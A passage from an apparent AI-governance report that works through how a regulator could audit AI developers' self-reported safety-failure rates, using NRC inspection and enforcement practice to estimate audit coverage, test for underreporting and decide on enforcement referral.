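Suppose the regulator oversees nine developers and has five inspectors, working a total of about 8,000 hours a year. The yearly check at a two-reactor site took the NRC about 30 hours. AI records are less standardised, so each quarterly check of a developer might take twice as long, about 60 hours. Checking all nine would then take about 2,200 hours a year. Two audits on the scale of METR's work at Anthropic would take another 2,200, leaving about 3,600 hours for undisclosed tests and for following up problems. If the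 regulator chose two developers to audit at random each year, including those it had recently audited, each developer would have a 53% chance of at least one audit in three years.

Even then, a check would cover only some of a developer's figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit (0.4 × 0.8) and 69% over three. The text recommends better detection and better targeting rather than more auditors. But even a perfect inspector who checked 8 of 20 controls would catch only 40% of the faults in an audit. Automated checks that covered all 20 would be more useful, even if they missed a fifth of the faults.

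### What to do with a discrepancy

An alarm justifies an investigation but doesn't prove misconduct. If a regulator ran 20 tests a year, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm even if every report were accurate.

Suppose the regulator finds nine failures in its 500,000 sessions, or 18 per million. If the reported rate of 4 per million were right, only about one sample in 4,000 would contain that many failures. The regulator should show the developer the nine sessions and let it contest them. If they are real failures, the developer should correct the published figure at once. Until it does, the regulator can mark the figure as unreliable, as the NRC does with a grey "D".

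The regulator then recalculates everything that depends on the figure, including whether it crosses a threshold. Suppose developers must add safeguards above 10 failures per million. The new estimate of 18 is above that threshold, but it is based on only nine failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 34. The regulator therefore samples more sessions. If it finds 40 failures in another 2 million, the plausible range narrows to between 14 and 27, all of it above the threshold. The regulator should also check earlier quarters and other figures from the same team, because the same mistake may have affected them.

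The last step is to decide whether to refer the case for enforcement. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Enforcement* (2020), the seriousness of inaccurate indicator data depends on which regulatory response it prevented, and the size of the error is not critical in itself. An AI regulator could apply the same rule. Here, reporting 4 instead of 20 would be serious because it let the developer avoid the extra safeguards, while reporting 4 instead of 8 would not have changed the response.

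NRC's *Enforcement Policy* also considers who found the error. A licensee that promptly finds and corrects a mistake before the agency relies on the information or questions it generally faces no action. If the error emerges later, some action normally follows even if the licensee corrects it. In the example, the regulator found the problem, so the developer wouldn't qualify for this leniency. Missing logs, or several errors that all favour the developer, would strengthen the case for referral. The developer should add the required safeguards as soon as the corrected figure crosses the threshold rather than wait for an enforcement case, which can take years.
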